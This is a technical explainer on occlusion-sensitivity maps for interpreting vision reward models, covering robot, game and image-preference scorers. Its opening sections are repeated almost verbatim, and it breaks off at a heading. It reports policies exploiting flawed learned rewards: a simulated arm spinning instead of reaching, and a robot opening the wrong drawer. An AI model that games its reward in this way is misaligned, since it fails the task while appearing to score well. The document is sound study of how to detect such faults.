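# Occlusion sensitivity methods for explaining reward models in vision tasks

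## What is a vision reward model, and what does hiding part of its input reveal?

Occlusion sensitivity shows which parts of an image a model's output depends on. One covers a small region of the image, runs the model again, records how much the output changes, then uncovers that region and covers the next. An occlusion map displays these changes as a picture. Researchers first used the method on image classifiers, which name the object in a photograph. It works equally well on a reward model, a learned function that scores how good an input is. A vision reward model scores images, videos or the frames of a game. Other systems train to raise this score, so it matters what the score depends on.

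### Three reward models

The simplest kind of vision reward model scores the frames of a video game. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) used recordings of play, ranked from worst to best, to train a network to score each frame so that better recordings get higher total scores. They then trained an agent on these scores instead of the game's own score. Across their games and simulated robots, the agent often did more than twice as well as the best recording.

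A reward model for robots usually takes a video and an instruction as input. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained two vision-language models, which take images and text together, to grade a robot's attempt at a task. Each model gives the whole attempt a progress score from 1 to 5. When a real robot learned from the larger model's scores, it succeeded more often than with scores from Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, but less often than with scores from people.

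The third example is a model that predicts which of two generated images people will prefer. For *Pick-a-Pic* (2023), Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues built a web app where users typed a prompt, saw two images, and picked one or declared a tie. They trained PickScore on more than half a million of these choices. It turns the prompt into one vector and the image into another, then outputs their inner product times a learned constant. Under a scoring rule that gives partial credit for ties, PickScore scored 70.5% at predicting users' choices, compared with 68.0% for human experts and 56.8% for random guessing. The experts were friends and colleagues of the researchers and did not know what picture the user had in mind, so the comparison slightly favors the model. PickScore was still in use in 2026, when *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*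 paired it with a newer model trained on about 5 million votes.

*Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways an image generator can use such a score. The generator can produce several candidates and keep the one with the highest reward, or further training can push all its outputs towards higher reward. The second use is reinforcement learning, which trains a policy, the rule by which an agent chooses its actions.

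### Regression and comparison

One of the two usual ways to train a reward model is regression, which fits the network to inputs labeled with their correct rewards. Games compute a score automatically, so they provide these labels without extra work. Someone has to label robot videos, and most existing robot datasets contain mostly successes. Lee and colleagues therefore created examples of failure by pairing a successful video with an instruction the robot had not carried out, or by cutting the video off before the task was complete.

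The other way is comparison. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. In some domains people found this easier than giving a score. To turn choices into rewards they used the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the probability that a person prefers input A to input B:

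$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Here r is the reward. For a clip, r(A) is the sum of the rewards along it. The formula gives A a 50% chance of being chosen if A and B have equal rewards, 73% if A's reward is higher by 1, and 88% if it is higher by 2. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Christiano and colleagues liken the result to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' points predicts who will win. Brown and colleagues' game model and PickScore use the same formula.

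The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Adding 100 to every reward changes no prediction, so a single PickScore value means nothing on its own. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) states that "only the gap between rewards matters, not their absolute values". Christiano and colleagues therefore shifted and rescaled their rewards to a mean of zero and a fixed spread before training an agent on them.

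A ranking alone gives the order of the outputs but not the size of the gaps between them. The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that people's choices are noisy, so how often they pick A over B carries information about how much better A is. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves this for rewards over sequences of actions. The size of the gap reflects how predictable the choice is. A gap of 1 means a 73% chance that the people in the training data would choose A. The same A and B can therefore have a different gap in a model trained on people who agree with each other more or less often.

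Regression avoids some of this because its unit comes from the labels. A 4 from Lee and colleagues' model, for example, refers to a written grading scale. Some models combine the two kinds of training. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses progress labels on expert demonstrations to anchor the scale, and comparisons to include unlabeled failed attempts. But there is no unit common to all models. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 models and finds the word "reward" used for success probabilities, completion percentages, preference utilities and expected returns. So when hiding part of an image lowers a reward by 0.4, we can't tell whether that drop is large or small without something to compare it with.

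### Why inspect the reward and not only the policy

Suppose a system learns what good driving is from a camera inside the car, which can see a dashboard light that comes on whenever the human driver brakes. The system could learn to reward braking when the light is on, and its rewards would look right on recordings of human driving. But the light comes on because the driver brakes, so it isn't a reason to brake. It is a spurious cue, meaning a feature that correlates with the true reward in the training data but does not make an outcome good. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) use this example in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* to argue for examining learned rewards directly.

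This example adapts one from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), which describes a system that copies a driver's actions and has no reward model. The system drives well if trained with the dashboard masked out, but if trained on the full image, it brakes only once the dashboard's brake indicator light is on. De Haan and colleagues produced the same effect in experiments by printing the previous action as a small symbol on the frames of Atari games. In Pong, imitators trained with the symbol predicted the expert's moves better on held-out data but played worse.

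Michaud and colleagues argue that a trained policy's bad behaviour isn't enough to identify such a fault, because the reward may be wrong or the learning algorithm may have failed to find good behaviour under a sound reward. Inspecting the reward separates these causes, and it can be done before anyone trains or deploys a policy.

They add that objectives tend to be simpler than the means of reaching them. For example, "get to the airport" is a short description, but the turns a driver takes to get there are hard to predict. I would put less weight on this argument today.

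## What is a vision reward model, and what does hiding part of its input reveal?

Occlusion sensitivity is a method for finding which parts of an image a model's output depends on. A researcher covers one small region of the image at a time, runs the model again, and records how much the output changes. Plotting these changes across the image produces an occlusion map. Researchers first used the method on image classifiers, which name the object in a photograph. They can also apply it to a reward model, a learned function that scores how good an input is. A vision reward model scores images, videos or the frames of a game. Other systems train to raise this score, so it matters what the score depends on.

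### Three reward models

The simplest kind of vision reward model scores the frames of a video game. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) started with recordings of play ranked from worst to best. They trained a network to give each frame a number, so that better recordings had higher totals than worse ones. They then trained an agent on these numbers instead of the game's own score. Across the games and simulated robots they tested, the agent often did more than twice as well as the best recording.

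For robots, the input is usually a video and an instruction. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained two vision-language models, which take both images and text, to give a robot's whole attempt at a task a progress score from 1 to 5. A real robot succeeded more often when it learned from the larger model's scores than from those of Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, but less often than when it learned from scores given by people.

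The third example predicts which of two generated pictures people will like better. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, built a web app where users typed a prompt, got two images and picked one or declared a tie. They trained PickScore on more than half a million of these choices. It converts the prompt and an image into one vector each, then outputs the inner product of the two vectors times a learned constant. PickScore matched users' choices 70.5% of the time, against 68.0% for human experts and 56.8% for random guessing, under a scoring rule with partial credit for ties. The experts were friends and colleagues of the researchers and did not know what picture the user had in mind, so the comparison slightly favors the model. PickScore is still in use. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) pairs it with a newer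 model trained on about 5 million votes.

*Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to use such a score with an image generator. The generator can produce several candidates and keep the one with the highest reward, or further training can push all its outputs towards higher reward. The second use is reinforcement learning, which trains a policy, the rule by which an agent chooses its actions.

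### Regression and comparison

In regression, one collects inputs labeled with their correct rewards and trains the network to predict those rewards. In a game, the score provides the labels automatically. Robot videos need someone to label them, and most existing robot datasets contain almost only successes. Lee and colleagues therefore created failures by pairing a successful video with an instruction that the robot had not carried out, or by cutting the video off before the task was complete.

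The other usual way to train a reward model is comparison. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. In some domains people found this easier than giving a score. To turn choices into rewards the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the probability that a person prefers input A to input B:

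$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Here r is the reward, which for a clip is the sum of the rewards along it. If A and B have equal rewards, the formula gives even odds. If A's reward is higher by 1, A has a 73% chance of being chosen, and if it is higher by 2, the chance is 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Christiano and colleagues liken the result to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' points predicts who will win. Brown and colleagues' game model and PickScore use the same formula.

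The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Adding 100 to every reward changes no prediction, so a single PickScore value means very little by itself. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) states that "only the gap between rewards matters, not their absolute values". Christiano and colleagues therefore shifted and rescaled their rewards to a mean of zero and a fixed spread before training an agent on them.

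A ranking of images gives only their order. The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that people's choices are noisy, so how often they pick image A over image B carries information about how much better A is. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) makes this point for rewards over sequences of actions. But the gap between two images' rewards measures how predictable the choice is. A gap of 1 means a 73% chance that the people in the training data would choose A. If those people agreed with each other more or less often, the same difference in quality would produce a different gap.

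Regression avoids some of this because its unit comes from the labels. A 4 from Lee and colleagues' model, for example, refers to a fixed grading scale. Some models combine regression with comparisons. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) used progress labels on expert demonstrations to anchor the scale, and comparisons to include unlabeled failed attempts. Still, different models don't share a unit. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) surveyed 114 of them in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* and found the term "reward" used for success probabilities, completion percentages, preference utilities and expected returns. So when hiding part of an image lowers a reward by 0.4, we can't tell whether that is a large drop without something to compare it with.

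### Why inspect the reward and not only the policy

Suppose a system learns what good driving is from a camera inside a car where a dashboard indicator lights up whenever the human driver brakes. The system could learn to reward braking when the light is on, and its rewards would look right on recordings of human driving. But the light is a result of braking, not a reason to brake. It is a spurious cue, which is a feature that correlates with the true reward in the training data but does not make an outcome good. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) use this example in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* to argue for examining learned rewards directly.

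This example is adapted from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), which describes a system that copies a driver's actions and has no reward model. The system drives well if it is trained with the dashboard masked out, but if it is trained on the full image, it brakes only when the dashboard's brake light is already on. The paper reproduces this effect in Atari games by printing the previous action as a small symbol on the frames. In Pong, imitators trained with the symbol predicted the expert's moves better on held-out data than those trained without it, but they played worse.

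Michaud and colleagues argue that training a policy and watching how it behaves can't reliably identify such a fault, because a bad policy has two possible causes. The reward may be wrong, or the learning algorithm may have failed to find good behaviour under a sound reward. Inspecting the reward separates these causes, and it can be done before anyone trains or deploys a policy.

They add that objectives tend to be simpler than the means of reaching them. "Get to the airport" is a short description, while the turns a driver takes to get there are hard to predict. This argument has held up less well, because an objective that is short in words may still need a very large network to compute it. Lee and colleagues' larger reward model has 8 billion parameters, and Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used it in *CriticHack* to train a robot policy with about 250 million.

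A reward model can also be accurate on held-out data without rewarding the intended behavior. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) learned rewards from comparisons for three simulated robot tasks. In one, an arm had to reach a target. The learned reward ranked 96.6% of unseen pairs correctly, but the policy trained on it succeeded in only 10% of attempts, compared with 82.7% for a policy trained on the true reward. The arm folded up and spun instead. The learned reward scored this spinning above the successful policy, so the fault lay in the reward and not in the algorithm that trained the policy. The inputs to these rewards were numbers such as joint angles, not images, but a camera image contains at least as many features that a reward model could wrongly rely on.

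Held-out accuracy is still useful. Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the success of the policy trained on it, over three simulated tasks. But an average can hide poor accuracy on the one kind of failure that training then makes more common. Luo and colleagues trained a robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using Robometer to supply the reward. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but attempts that opened a different drawer and failed to open the right one rose by 10.9 points. When the robot was trained on the simulator's own record of task completion instead, only success rose. Before training, Robometer scored a random success above a random failure about 85% of the time, but above a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time, which is close to chance.

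Image preference models have a similar problem. The two images in a training pair usually differ in style and flaws as well as in how well they match the prompt, so a model can predict which one people preferred from appearance. Su and colleagues controlled for appearance by scoring the same image against a correct description and an incorrect one. PickScore scored the correct description higher 50.6% of the time on one set of spatial relations and 52.8% on one set of counting problems, where guessing gives 50%. Attractiveness is less clearly a spurious cue than the brake light, because people do like attractive images, but it becomes one when the score is used to measure faithfulness to the prompt.

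### The grey square

One could test the driving reward directly by covering the dashboard light in a frame where the car brakes, leaving the rest of the frame unchanged, and checking whether the reward falls. The test goes back to *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), in which Zeiler and Fergus examined whether an image classifier used the object in a photograph or just its surroundings. Their network, trained on 1.3 million photographs, assigned each image a probability for each of 1,000 classes. They slid a grey square over test photographs and, at each position, recorded the probability of the correct class and the most probable label. They also recorded the activity of the fifth-layer feature map that had responded most strongly to the uncovered image.

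Zeiler and Fergus showed three photographs. In the first, of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the top label became "tennis ball" because the ball was still visible. In the second, of a car, the strongest internal feature responded to lettering on the bodywork, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel. In the third, of a dog among people, the strongest feature responded to human faces, but hiding the dog lowered the probability of the correct class the most. They concluded that the network was locating the objects. Three pictures illustrate that claim but don't show how often it holds. The second and third also show that even the most active feature inside a network can be a poor guide to what its output depends on.

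The same procedure works on a reward model if we measure the change in reward instead of class probability, but the result is harder to interpret. A fall in probability from 0.9 to 0.1 is clearly large, while rewards have no such fixed scale. A reward also only goes up or down, whereas the classifier's new label, "tennis ball", gave a clue to what its output depended on once the face was hidden. Michaud and colleagues, who believed they were the first to apply interpretability methods for neural networks to reward functions, used a blur instead of a grey square. The choice of replacement matters because a model may react to the grey or the blur itself. In one Atari game, their map highlighted the score display. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) applies masking to robot policies by blurring random parts of a robot's camera image and measuring how much the chosen action changes.

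In computer vision, "occlusion" can also mean that one object stands in front of another in the scene. *AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt for a chef's hat hidden behind a snowball. Evidence can also be missing because of the camera view. The survey by Liang and colleagues reports that none of 27 robot evaluators indicated when the view needed to judge the task was missing. Such cases concern how a model handles incomplete evidence. In an occlusion test, the experimenter covers part of an image and can compare the rewards for that image with and without the cover.

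Gradient saliency maps and attention maps look much like occlusion maps. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) introduced gradient saliency maps for image classifiers. They show the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel, which measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in that pixel. One backward pass through the network produces the whole map, but changing any single pixel of a ball may barely affect the reward even if the reward depends on the ball. Michaud and colleagues preferred occlusion for large images for this reason. An attention map plots weights inside a transformer, the type of network behind most vision-language models. These weights control how much each image region feeds into a given step of the computation, but a large weight does not establish that removing the region would change the reward.

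## How is an occlusion map of a reward computed?

Computing an occlusion map requires only the model's output, so the method works on any model that returns a number. A patch is the region hidden in one step, usually a small square. The stride is the number of pixels the patch moves between steps, and the fill is what replaces the hidden pixels, such as flat grey.

1. Run the model on the complete input and store the reward.
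2. Cover one patch with the fill.
3. Run the model again, keeping everything else the same, including any prompt or instruction.
4. Subtract the new reward from the original one, and store the difference for every pixel under the patch.
5. Uncover the patch, move it by the stride, and repeat steps 2 to 4 until the patches have covered the whole image.
6. For each pixel, average the differences from all the patches that covered it.

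Captum, a software library for explaining neural networks, computes occlusion maps this way. It requires a stride no larger than the patch, because a larger one would leave strips of the image uncovered. If the patches don't fit the image exactly, the last one in a row extends past the edge and hides less of the image than the others, so a small change in reward there may only reflect the smaller hidden area.

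Researchers also differ in how they assign the changes to pixels. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) gave each pixel the change from the patch centered on it, and padded the image with zeros so that the map would reach the edges. Brown and colleagues summed the changes from all the patches covering a pixel instead of averaging them. With their 3-pixel patch and a stride of 1, nine patches cover a pixel in the middle of the frame but one covers a corner pixel. A summed map therefore looks weaker near the edges even if the model is equally sensitive there.

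### Signed and absolute change

Write $r(x)$ for the reward of input $x$, and $r(x_{\setminus P})$ for the reward with patch $P$ hidden. The signed change is

$$\Delta_P = r(x) - r(x_{\setminus P})$$

The change in reward, $\Delta_P$, is positive if the patch raised the reward and negative if it lowered the reward. The absolute change, $|\Delta_P|$, drops the sign.

Suppose a robot has to pick up a cup, and a reward model scores a photograph of the scene. The cup adds 3 to the reward, the robot's gripper adds 1, and some clutter on the table subtracts 2, so the complete image has a reward of 2. Hiding each region in turn gives these values:

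| Hidden region | Reward | Signed change | Absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | −1 | +3 | 3 |
| Gripper | 1 | +1 | 1 |
| Clutter | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| Empty table | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The signed map shows that the cup and the gripper raise the reward and the clutter lowers it. In the absolute map, the clutter is twice as bright as the gripper, but the map doesn't show that the clutter lowers the reward. A faulty model in which clutter raised the reward by the same amount would produce the same absolute map. Brown and colleagues used absolute changes, so their maps show which regions affected the reward but not whether they raised or lowered it.

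Absolute values are useful for averaging over many images. If a region adds 2 to the reward in half of the images and subtracts 2 in the other half, its average signed change is zero even though it affects the reward in every image. It is best to store the signed changes, since absolute values can be computed from them later but not the reverse.

The order of operations matters too. Imagine the same scene as a row of five cells, with a patch two cells wide and a stride of one cell:

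| | Table | Cup | Gripper | Table | Clutter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the reward | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Average of signed changes | 3 | 3.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 | −2 |
| Average of absolute changes | 3 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2 |

The empty cell on the left gets a value of 3 because the only patch that covers it also covers the cup. The other empty cell gets −0.5 if we average first and 1.5 if we take absolute values first, though its true contribution is zero. A map can't separate things that are closer together than the width of a patch, so the exact outline of a bright area is unreliable.

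The example also assumes that contributions add up. Suppose instead that the model gives 3 points only if both the cup and the gripper are visible. Hiding either one then lowers the reward by 3 points, so the changes total 6 although the whole reward is 3. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the term completeness for the property that the contributions sum to the difference between the output and a baseline. Occlusion maps don't have this property in general. Each value is the effect of removing one patch from an otherwise complete image, so we can't use the map to divide the reward into shares.

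### Which output to record

Many reward models end in a layer, often called a scalar head, that outputs a single number. An occlusion map can use that number before or after any rescaling. Xplique's *Occlusion sensitivity*, the documentation for a similar library, defines a classifier's map using its scores before they become probabilities. Brown and colleagues' game model has a comparable step, in which its output passes through a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, before the agent receives it. A fall from 6 to 5 in the raw output becomes a fall of only 0.004 after the sigmoid, whereas a fall from 0.5 to −0.5 becomes a fall of 0.24. The raw output is better for studying what the model learned, and the rescaled output is better for studying what the agent received.

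When a model scores two images separately and compares them, we measure how covering a region changes the difference between the scores. If we cover only parts of image A, image B's score stays fixed, so the change in the difference equals the change in A's score. For PickScore, the score must include the learned constant by which Kirstain and colleagues multiply the inner product. They trained the score with that constant, so a change in the inner product alone is on a different scale.

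Some models process both inputs together. *Robometer*, the robot reward model by Liang and colleagues, has one output for the progress in a single video and another for which of two videos is better. The preference output does not score each video separately, so the map of one video depends on the other. *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences* (Gambashidze, Li and colleagues, 2025) ranked several images by comparing each with a randomly chosen anchor image. A map of one of those images would also depend on the anchor, so the anchor has to stay the same for every patch.

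#### Models that write their rating

A vision-language model may write its rating as text, for example a grade from 1 to 5. The written grade is a poor choice because it only moves in whole steps. Before writing a grade, however, the model assigns a probability to each possible one. Gambashidze and colleagues multiplied each rating by its probability and added up the results to get an expected rating:

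$$\hat{s} = \sum_i r_i \, p(r_i)$$

Say the model gives grade 3 a probability of 0.1, grade 4 a probability of 0.6 and grade 5 a probability of 0.3, so the expected rating is 4.2. Hiding the gripper changes the probabilities to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, and the expected rating falls to 3.7. The most likely grade is 4 both times, so a map of written grades would show no change.

A related option is to ask a yes-or-no question. In *TOPReward*, Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026) gave a model a robot video with the statement that it completes a certain task, and used the log-probability of the answer "True" as the reward. They suspected that open-weight models understand videos better than the numbers they write would indicate. With the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, the reward had a rank correlation of 0.94 with frame order in successful videos. An earlier method, in which the same model wrote a progress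 value for each of a set of shuffled frames, had a correlation of 0.32. The methods differ in more than their output, so the written numbers don't account for the whole gap. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a different set of robot videos, the written numbers did better.

Chen and colleagues also rescaled the rewards within each video to run from 0 to 1, for plotting and evaluation. Occlusion maps shouldn't be computed from these rescaled values, because hiding a region in one frame can change the highest or lowest reward in the video, which shifts the rescaled values of frames whose original rewards stayed the same.

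The last option is to fix an answer and measure how much less likely it becomes. De Grandis, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *DocAttriBench*, did this for questions about documents, with a method called MAPPET. It hides one element of the page at a time, such as a paragraph or a table, and measures the rise in the perplexity of the answer. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, where a token is a short piece of text. In logarithms, the score for element $Q$ of page $x$ is

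$$\Delta_Q = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[ \log P(t_i \mid x) - \log P(t_i \mid x_{\setminus Q}) \right]$$

where $t_1, \dots, t_N$ are the tokens of the answer and each probability also depends on the tokens before it. This is a signed change like the one above, with the average log-probability of the answer as the output. De Grandis and colleagues kept an example only if the top element scored at least 0.1, which corresponds to a fall of about 10% in the typical probability of a token, and if it was clearly ahead of the runner-up.

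They then checked the chosen elements by hiding them again. With Qwen2.5-VL, the average log-probability fell by 0.91, compared with 0.23 when they hid random regions. This result is partly circular, because the same model had picked the elements by this measure. InternVL2.5 provides a fairer test, since it comes from a different model family and had no part in choosing the elements. Its average log-probability fell by 0.71 for the chosen elements and 0.18 for random regions.

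Answer likelihood can give a region's score the wrong sign when a reward model outputs a grade, a problem that doesn't arise with documents. Suppose the model's original grade is 4, and hiding the clutter shifts probability from 4 towards 5. The probability of "4" goes down, so the clutter gets a positive score, as if it had raised the reward. The expected rating goes up, so scoring by its drop correctly gives the clutter a negative score. I would use the expected rating for grades, and answer likelihood for a fixed verdict such as "True" or for a written explanation.

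If a model writes out its reasoning before the rating, we must also decide whether to keep that reasoning fixed while we cover parts of the image. Fixed reasoning may still describe what we have hidden, but if the model writes new reasoning for every patch, random variation in the text can change the rating. Gambashidze and colleagues replaced the reasoning of their image-preference model with the sentence "I have finished thinking", and its accuracy was 73%, compared with 72% with its own reasoning. The same replacement lowered accuracy from 76% to 70% in another version, which they had trained to write reasoning that a second model found convincing. Fixing the text probably matters little for the first version, but the second version gets part of the evidence for its rating from the text.

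In *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space*, Valois, Niinuma and Fukui (2023) measured how far hiding a region moves the network's internal features just before its final layer, rather than recording a score. This distance includes changes that the final layer ignores, and it has no sign. It is therefore a weak choice for a reward model, where we want to know what raises or lowers the reward.

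### Units and the preference margin

Comparisons determine only the differences between rewards, so the rewards contain an arbitrary constant. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this constant can differ from prompt to prompt, because people only compare outputs for the same prompt.

Adding a constant to every reward doesn't affect the signed change, because the constant cancels in the subtraction. It does affect the percentage change. A fall from 2 to 1 is 50%, but if we add 100 to every reward, the same fall is from 102 to 101, or about 1%. Dividing a map by its largest value or by its total removes the unit, so a map whose largest change is 0.01 can look identical to one whose largest change is 3.

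For a model trained on comparisons, a natural way to judge whether a change in reward is large is to compare it with the preference margin, which is the difference between the rewards of the two inputs. A drop in the preferred input's reward flips the choice only if it is larger than the margin. Suppose image A beats image B by a margin of 0.5. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, A has a 0.62 chance of being preferred. If hiding a region of A lowers its reward by 1, the margin becomes −0.5 and the chance falls to 0.38, so B now has the higher reward. If A had been ahead by 5, the same drop would have moved the chance from 0.993 to 0.982.

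An occlusion map of a preference model should come with the reward margin and the image used for comparison. If a generator produces several candidates and keeps the best, the obvious comparison is with the runner-up. For a model trained on grades, changes in reward can be read on the grading scale instead, so a change of 0.5 is half a grade.

One can also hide the same region in both images. The change in the margin is then the change in A's reward minus the change in B's. Suppose two robot photographs from the same camera show the same table, and the table adds 0.8 to both rewards. A map of either photograph highlights the table, but hiding it in both leaves the margin unchanged, so the table does not affect which photograph gets the higher reward. Hiding the same region in both only makes sense when the two images line up, and two pictures from an image generator rarely do.

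Adding a constant to a reward leaves its occlusion map unchanged but can change how an agent behaves. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) shows that, when episodes vary in length, two rewards that differ by a constant can have different best policies, even though they predict the same preferences between clips. For example, adding 1 to the reward of every step can make it worthwhile for an agent to put off finishing the task. Rewards with different maps can also lead to the same policy.

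### Patch size, stride and cost

Selvaraju and colleagues compared square patches with sides of 10, 15, 25, 35, 45 and 90 pixels on a photograph containing a cat and a dog, and mapped the score for "tiger cat". They chose 35 pixels as a good trade-off between a sharp map and a smooth one. In a 224-pixel image, a 35-pixel patch hides about 2% of the area, while a 90-pixel patch hides 16%. They judged the maps by appearance, and a smooth map isn't necessarily accurate, so I wouldn't treat 35 pixels as a general recommendation.

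Other work uses much smaller patches. *Interpreting Low-level Vision Models with Causal Effect Maps* (2024) recommends 8-pixel patches for a 256-pixel image. It studies networks that restore or sharpen images, where fine texture matters more than whole objects. Brown and colleagues used 3-pixel patches for game frames, where a ball may be only a few pixels wide.

A patch that is too large or too small can mislead. A large patch may hide the cup and the clutter together, so that their effects of +3 and −2 combine into a change of only +1. A small patch may leave so much of the cup visible that the reward hardly changes, making the cup look unimportant on the map. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) describes the same trade-off for recordings of brain activity, where windows that are too short fail to disturb features spread out over time.

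A patch should be about as large as the feature being tested. If that size is unknown, computing the map at two or three patch sizes is useful. If a region stands out only with a large patch, the model may be responding to something spread over that whole area, or to several features that can substitute for each other. Some variants use random or learned masks instead of a fixed square.

The stride determines how densely the map samples the image, and it has a large effect on cost. For a square image with sides of $W$ pixels, a patch of $p$ pixels and a stride of $s$, the number of covered images is

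$$\left( \frac{W - p}{s} + 1 \right)^2$$

if the patches fit exactly. A 224-pixel image with a 32-pixel patch and a stride of 16 needs 13 positions in each direction, or 169 passes through the model, plus one for the complete image. Halving the stride to 8 raises this to 625, and a stride of 1 takes it to more than 37,000. Brown and colleagues covered each of four frames separately. If each frame is 84 pixels wide, as is usual for Atari games, that makes 82 × 82 × 4 = 26,896 passes for one map.

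This is practical for their network, which has four small convolutional layers, but a large vision-language model could take much longer. If one pass took a second, 169 passes would take about three minutes and 26,896 would take seven and a half hours. Captum can process several covered images at once, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the amount of computation. A method that needs several passes per reward multiplies the total. Chen and colleagues score the beginning of a video at several lengths to get a progress curve, so with 15 lengths, 169 patches would require 2,535 passes.

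Gradient methods need much less computation than occlusion. Grad-CAM, for example, produces a coarse map from one forward pass and part of a backward pass. It weights the feature maps in a late layer of the network by how strongly the output responds to them. But Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with occlusion on 2,510 images and found an average rank correlation of only 0.25. This was higher than for the competing methods they tested, but too low for Grad-CAM to replace occlusion. A more promising way to save time is to start with a large patch and stride, then repeat the procedure with smaller ones where the reward changed, although the first round may miss small objects.

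### Stacks of frames and video

A single frame of a game doesn't show which way the ball is moving, so Brown and colleagues' model takes a stack of four consecutive frames. They moved the patch over one frame at a time and produced a separate map for each. One could instead cover the same place in all four frames at once, which would need only 6,724 passes but would measure something different.

Hiding a region in one frame tests whether the reward depends on that region at that moment when the other frames are still visible. Suppose a robot video has 16 frames and a cup stands still throughout. Hiding the cup in one frame may not change the reward, because it is still visible in the other 15, but hiding it in all 16 might lower the reward by 3. A map made one frame at a time would wrongly show the cup as irrelevant.

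Hiding a region in every frame tests whether the reward depends on that region at any time, but it can't show when. A fixed patch covers a moving object, such as a gripper, in only some frames, so the patch has to follow the object to hide it throughout.

Covering an object in only one frame makes it seem to flicker, and a model that responds to motion may react to that. If the ball disappears from the second of four frames, the reward may change because the model no longer gets the ball's position or because the motion looks impossible. Hiding the ball in all four frames removes the flicker but also removes all the evidence of motion, so comparing the two results only partly separates these explanations.

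In Captum, the user chooses between these tests by setting the shape of the patch, which can extend over time as well as height and width. The patch can span a single frame, a short interval, or every frame of the video. For color images, it also needs to span all three color channels, because covering only one leaves the object visible in the other two.

If the model scores each frame, one must also choose which frame's reward to record. Robometer's progress estimate for a frame depends only on that frame and earlier ones, so covering part of frame 10 can't affect the estimates for frames 1 to 9. A change in those estimates would point to a bug. The estimate for frame 10 shows the immediate effect, and the estimate for the last frame shows whether the effect persists.

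For models trained on whole clips, the relevant number is usually the sum of the rewards. Brown and colleagues trained their game model on the totals of clips mostly 50 to 100 observations long. If hiding a region lowers each reward by 0.02, the total over 50 observations falls by 1, enough to reverse a comparison with a margin of 0.5. A map of a single observation would show only the 0.02 change, so the same region would look negligible.

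## What do the main variants of occlusion measure?

Sliding-patch occlusion hides one region at a time and leaves the rest of the image visible. Other variants hide many regions at once or search for the smallest region that changes the output. Two variants can give different maps of the same reward model and both be correct, because they measure different things.

*Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 methods by three choices: how to remove part of the input, which output to explain, and how to summarize the effects. The sliding patch removes a region by painting over it, explains the model's score, and summarizes the effect as the difference in score. Researchers can mix these choices freely, and a longer paper, *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020), builds and compares more than 60 new combinations.

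To compare the summaries, divide the image into regions and write $v(S)$ for the reward when only the regions in the set $S$ are visible. The fill covers everything else. If $D$ is the set of all regions, the signed change from hiding region $i$ is

$$v(D) - v(D \setminus \{i\})$$

### Cues that replace or need each other

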